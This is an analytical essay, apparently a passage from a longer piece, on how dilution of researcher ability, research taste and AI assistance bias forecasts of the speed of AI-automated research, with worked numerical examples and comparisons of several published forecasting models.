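The error can be much larger when AI systems replace human researchers, because adding copies of an AI system doesn't lower their average quality. A headcount-based r incorporates the human κ, so it understates the effect of adding AI copies.

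This error compounds over time. In Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. If experiments need no compute, p equals λ.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, experiments need no compute, and the first doubling takes a month. If λ is 0.6 and κ is 0.7, a forecaster who ignores κ will estimate λ at 0.42.

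| | Estimated from headcount | Corrected for dilution |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| λ | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | 8% longer | 5% shorter |
| Time for ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain | 14 months | 8 months |

Dilution can also distort estimates of how much progress speeds up when AI replaces human researchers. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They give labour and compute equal weight and set λ to 0.6, so the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast. Faster thinking contributes more, a further factor of 5.5, because they don't apply λ to speed. Together, they make progress about 15 times as fast.

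If Davidson and Houlden's λ had come from headcounts with a κ of 0.7, the value for identical copies would be 0.86. The extra copies would then contribute a factor of 4.3, and progress would be about 24 times as fast. They also consider surveys and other evidence, and their simulation uses a range from 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The corrected figure of 24 falls within that range.

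Extra copies of an AI system can still contribute less for reasons other than dilution. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can reach only the low-hanging fruit. A second robot is as good as the first, but neither is much use once the low apples are gone. If AI systems can do only part of a researcher's job, a forecast that counts each copy as a full researcher will be too high, even if it corrects for dilution.

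### A company with slower, weaker researchers

There is little direct evidence on how much faster progress would be if all researchers were excellent and worked at many times human speed. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much slower progress would be if researchers were fewer, slower and weaker. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

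| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time to work | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Ability of staff | Nobody above NormalCorp's median | The usual mix at a leading AI company | Everyone world-class |

The different amounts of time stand for different speeds of thought. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers do 50 years of work in a year.

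Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. By symmetry, he expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects little from AutomatedCorp must believe either that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, or that the gains from better researchers happen to end at about the level of today's staff.

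The comparison between SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp doesn't isolate the effect of researcher ability, because the companies also differ in size and speed. The effects of losing and gaining ability may also be unequal. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp keeps researchers of that standard and brings everyone else up to it. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that having a few excellent researchers may matter a great deal, while having many more may matter less.

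Suppose a company has 10 people of ability 20 and 90 of ability 1, for a total of 290. If everyone had ability 1, the total would fall by a factor of 2.9, to 100. If everyone had ability 20, it would rise by a factor of 6.9, to 2,000. The gain is larger than the loss when abilities simply add up. But the best ten people may matter mainly because they choose which experiments everyone else runs. A hundred people that good might not choose much better than ten, and then the loss would be larger than the gain.

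### Does compute leave room for better researchers?

Better researchers may add little if they spend most of their time waiting for experiments. How much they add depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, where labour combines the number, speed and ability of researchers. The table assumes that the two inputs currently have equal weight and that compute stays fixed.

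| | Research input if labour falls to a fiftieth | Research input if labour rises 50-fold | The same rise, wrongly applying a human κ of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 7.1 times lower | 7.1 times higher | 3.9 times higher |
| σ = 0.5 | 26 times lower | 2.0 times higher | 1.9 times higher |

If σ is 1, gains and losses are symmetrical, as in Greenblatt's argument, and applying the human κ to AI copies understates the gain by almost half. If σ is 0.5, SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little, because fixed compute would allow research input to double at most. The correction for dilution would then hardly matter.

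Companies balance their spending on staff and compute, which is one reason to expect such an asymmetry. If a farm has the right amount of water for its land, losing most of the water ruins the harvest, while a hundred times as much water hardly helps. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research is so finely balanced. The compute available for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012, so researchers have worked with very different ratios of labour to compute. This argument is weaker if the scarce input is large experiments, whose number may have changed much less.

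Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and whose researchers are only as good as the median person at a leading AI company. The aliens could use the same argument about compute to conclude that faster and better researchers would make little difference, but human researchers would probably prove them wrong. Unless we know how close our own abilities are to some absolute limit, we could be making the same mistake.

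But humans can learn something about their position from how they use compute. The aliens would struggle to write enough code to keep their computers busy, so they would have little reason to buy more. If human researchers often wait for compute, their situation is different, and an argument from symmetry is less convincing. Such waiting wouldn't settle what better researchers could achieve, since they might design experiments that need less compute.

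Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. The wording would matter, because a manager who imagines doubling the staff through ordinary hiring will include dilution in the answer, while one who imagines duplicating the current team won't. Asking about both hiring and duplication would give a rough estimate of dilution at that company and a better guide to the effect of AI copies.

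### Copies may duplicate each other's work

Many AI researchers might try the same ideas at the same time. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by assuming that the 50-fold increase in staff from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp increases useful labour only about threefold. That corresponds to a λ of 0.3, compared with the 0.7 they use between SlowCorp and NormalCorp. They also assume that AI researchers have overcome any lack of variety in their thinking that might otherwise lead them all to miss the same ideas.

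Copies of one model might duplicate more work than human researchers do, because they share training and habits. This could hide the error from ignoring dilution. In the earlier example, the forecaster used a λ of 0.42 when the true human value was 0.6. If λ for identical copies were also 0.42, the forecast would be right by accident. If copies coordinated better than people, for example by sharing every result immediately, λ could be above 0.6, and the forecast would be further off than if it were 0.6.

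*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. Such limits would reduce the benefit of running more copies of an AI system, but not the benefit of making each copy more capable. Forecasts therefore need to represent the number of researchers and their ability separately.

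### How forecasting models represent ability

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's earlier model of AI progress and Epoch AI's GATE model divide research into tasks and measure an AI system's ability by the share of those tasks it can do.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also models "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. In the model, someone three standard deviations above the human median in taste has research ideas about 3.7 times as good, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of ideas by about 1.55. By the same rule, an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good, though the model limits taste, which makes the increase smaller at high levels.

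A measure like this can represent dilution directly. If the taste of a company's typical researcher fell by half a standard deviation, that researcher's ideas would be worth about 20% less. But the AI Futures Project's model applies the same penalty for parallel work to people and AI systems. If the penalty comes from human headcounts, the model also applies any dilution in it to the AI copies.

Research taste can have a large effect on a forecast. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* distinguishes a superhuman coder, which can carry out experiments but needn't be good at choosing them, from a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human. Davidson and Houlden report that, in AI 2027's forecast, the first makes software progress five times as fast and the second 417 times as fast. Most of the predicted acceleration therefore depends on research taste, which a count of programmers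 doesn't measure.

Not every model needs to distinguish taste from engineering. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the research organisation METR, treats them as a single skill. METR presents it as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how fast progress will be afterwards.

Davidson and Houlden instead convert ability into extra copies. They count an improvement in an AI system's ability as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. In their central case, p is 0.3, so twice as many copies make progress 23% faster. An improvement in ability that makes progress 50% faster therefore counts as 3.9 times as many copies, and one that makes progress ten times as fast counts as more than 2,000 times as many.

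Real copies might stop being useful long before there were 2,000 times as many, but the conversion uses copies only as a unit of measurement. It can still work if higher ability keeps speeding up research at the same rate. It fails if ability has an effect that no number of copies could match, or if its benefits run out sooner than expected.

The conversion also brings back some of the cancellation. If an analyst works out the value of copies from human headcounts with a κ of 0.7, the correct p for identical copies is 0.43 instead of 0.3. An improvement that makes progress 50% faster is then worth 2.6 times as many copies instead of 3.9, which is 30% less when measured in doublings. Correcting past research input for dilution raises r by 43%, but correcting the value of ability lowers r by 30%, so the two corrections cancel out. In that case, r needs correcting only for the part of progress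 that comes from running more copies, not the part that comes from greater ability.

### Ability in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*

Cunningham and colleagues adjust for the ability of AI systems but not of people. They measure the growth of human research labour by company headcounts, which roughly triple each year, so a new recruit counts as much as an experienced researcher. Algorithmic efficiency and compute for experiments also triple each year in their calculation, so they set the return to research at 1.

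One measure of AI labour is C^γ × K, where K is the compute that companies use to run AI researchers, C is the capability of those researchers, and γ (gamma) determines how much capability counts relative to the number of copies. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies C by about 2.72. Earlier research implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so each point is equivalent to running between 16% and 35% more copies.

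In their model, a one-point gain raises research input by roughly γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is a 15% increase, so that share would have to reach half if γ is 0.3, and 100% if γ is 0.15. The actual share is unknown.

In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain relationship in the model is the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress. The paper leaves research taste to future work.

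### When AI does part of the research

Researcher counts also become a poorer measure of research input as AI does more of the work. The companies' own figures suggest this is happening quickly.

| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its code that Claude writes | Under 5% before Claude Code, 80% in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024 |
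| OpenAI | Share of research compute that goes to running coding agents | 100 times higher after six months, as of July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Daily spending on coding agents by the median researcher | Close to $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August |

These figures are all self-reported. The first comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as summarised in *RSI Is the New AGI*, and Cunningham and colleagues cite the next two. Willison (2026) reproduces the OpenAI chart that the last figure comes from. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. At 250 working days a year, $600 a day is $150,000 per researcher, so a measure based only on staff would miss an important cost.

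None of these figures gives AI's share of the research. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because an AI system can write long programs that add little, and a researcher's main contribution may be deciding what to test. A 100-fold increase also means little without the starting point. If the share of research compute used to run coding agents rose from 0.01% to 1%, it would still be a small input.

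Growth in research input depends heavily on the average share of research spending that went to compute for coding agents over the six months. If the other inputs tripled each year, they grew by 0.55 in logs over half a year. Including a 100-fold rise in this compute raises growth in total input to only 0.59 if its share was 1%, but to about 0.95 if its share was 10%, and a headcount wouldn't show any of this increase.

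Estimates of how much AI helps researchers are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, but they think this is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and may count work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do.

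The evidence on research taste is mixed too. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a test called TASTE, in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human experts agreed with one another 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 scored only slightly above chance and the other leading models had scores consistent with chance. The test has only 92 pairs, so a model guessing at random could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%, and modest skill would be hard to detect.

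AI assistance biases a headcount-based r in the opposite direction from dilution. In the first example, headcount grew by 0.50 a year and falling ability subtracted 0.15. If AI assistance added 0.15, effective input would grow by 0.50, the same as headcount, so the headcount-based r would be correct. If it added 0.30, effective input would grow by 0.65 and the headcount-based r would eventually be 30% too high. An estimate covering years before and after coding agents arrived would mix the two errors.

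As AI labour grows, dilution among human researchers matters less for total research input. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of the leading companies will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI. Suppose a company has 4,000 people and 40,000 AI systems, each of which does half as much research as a person. A 20% error in estimating the people's average ability changes the estimate of total research input by only about 3%. But forecasters still estimate r mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, so mismeasuring those people's ability can affect a forecast long after people are a small part of the workforce.
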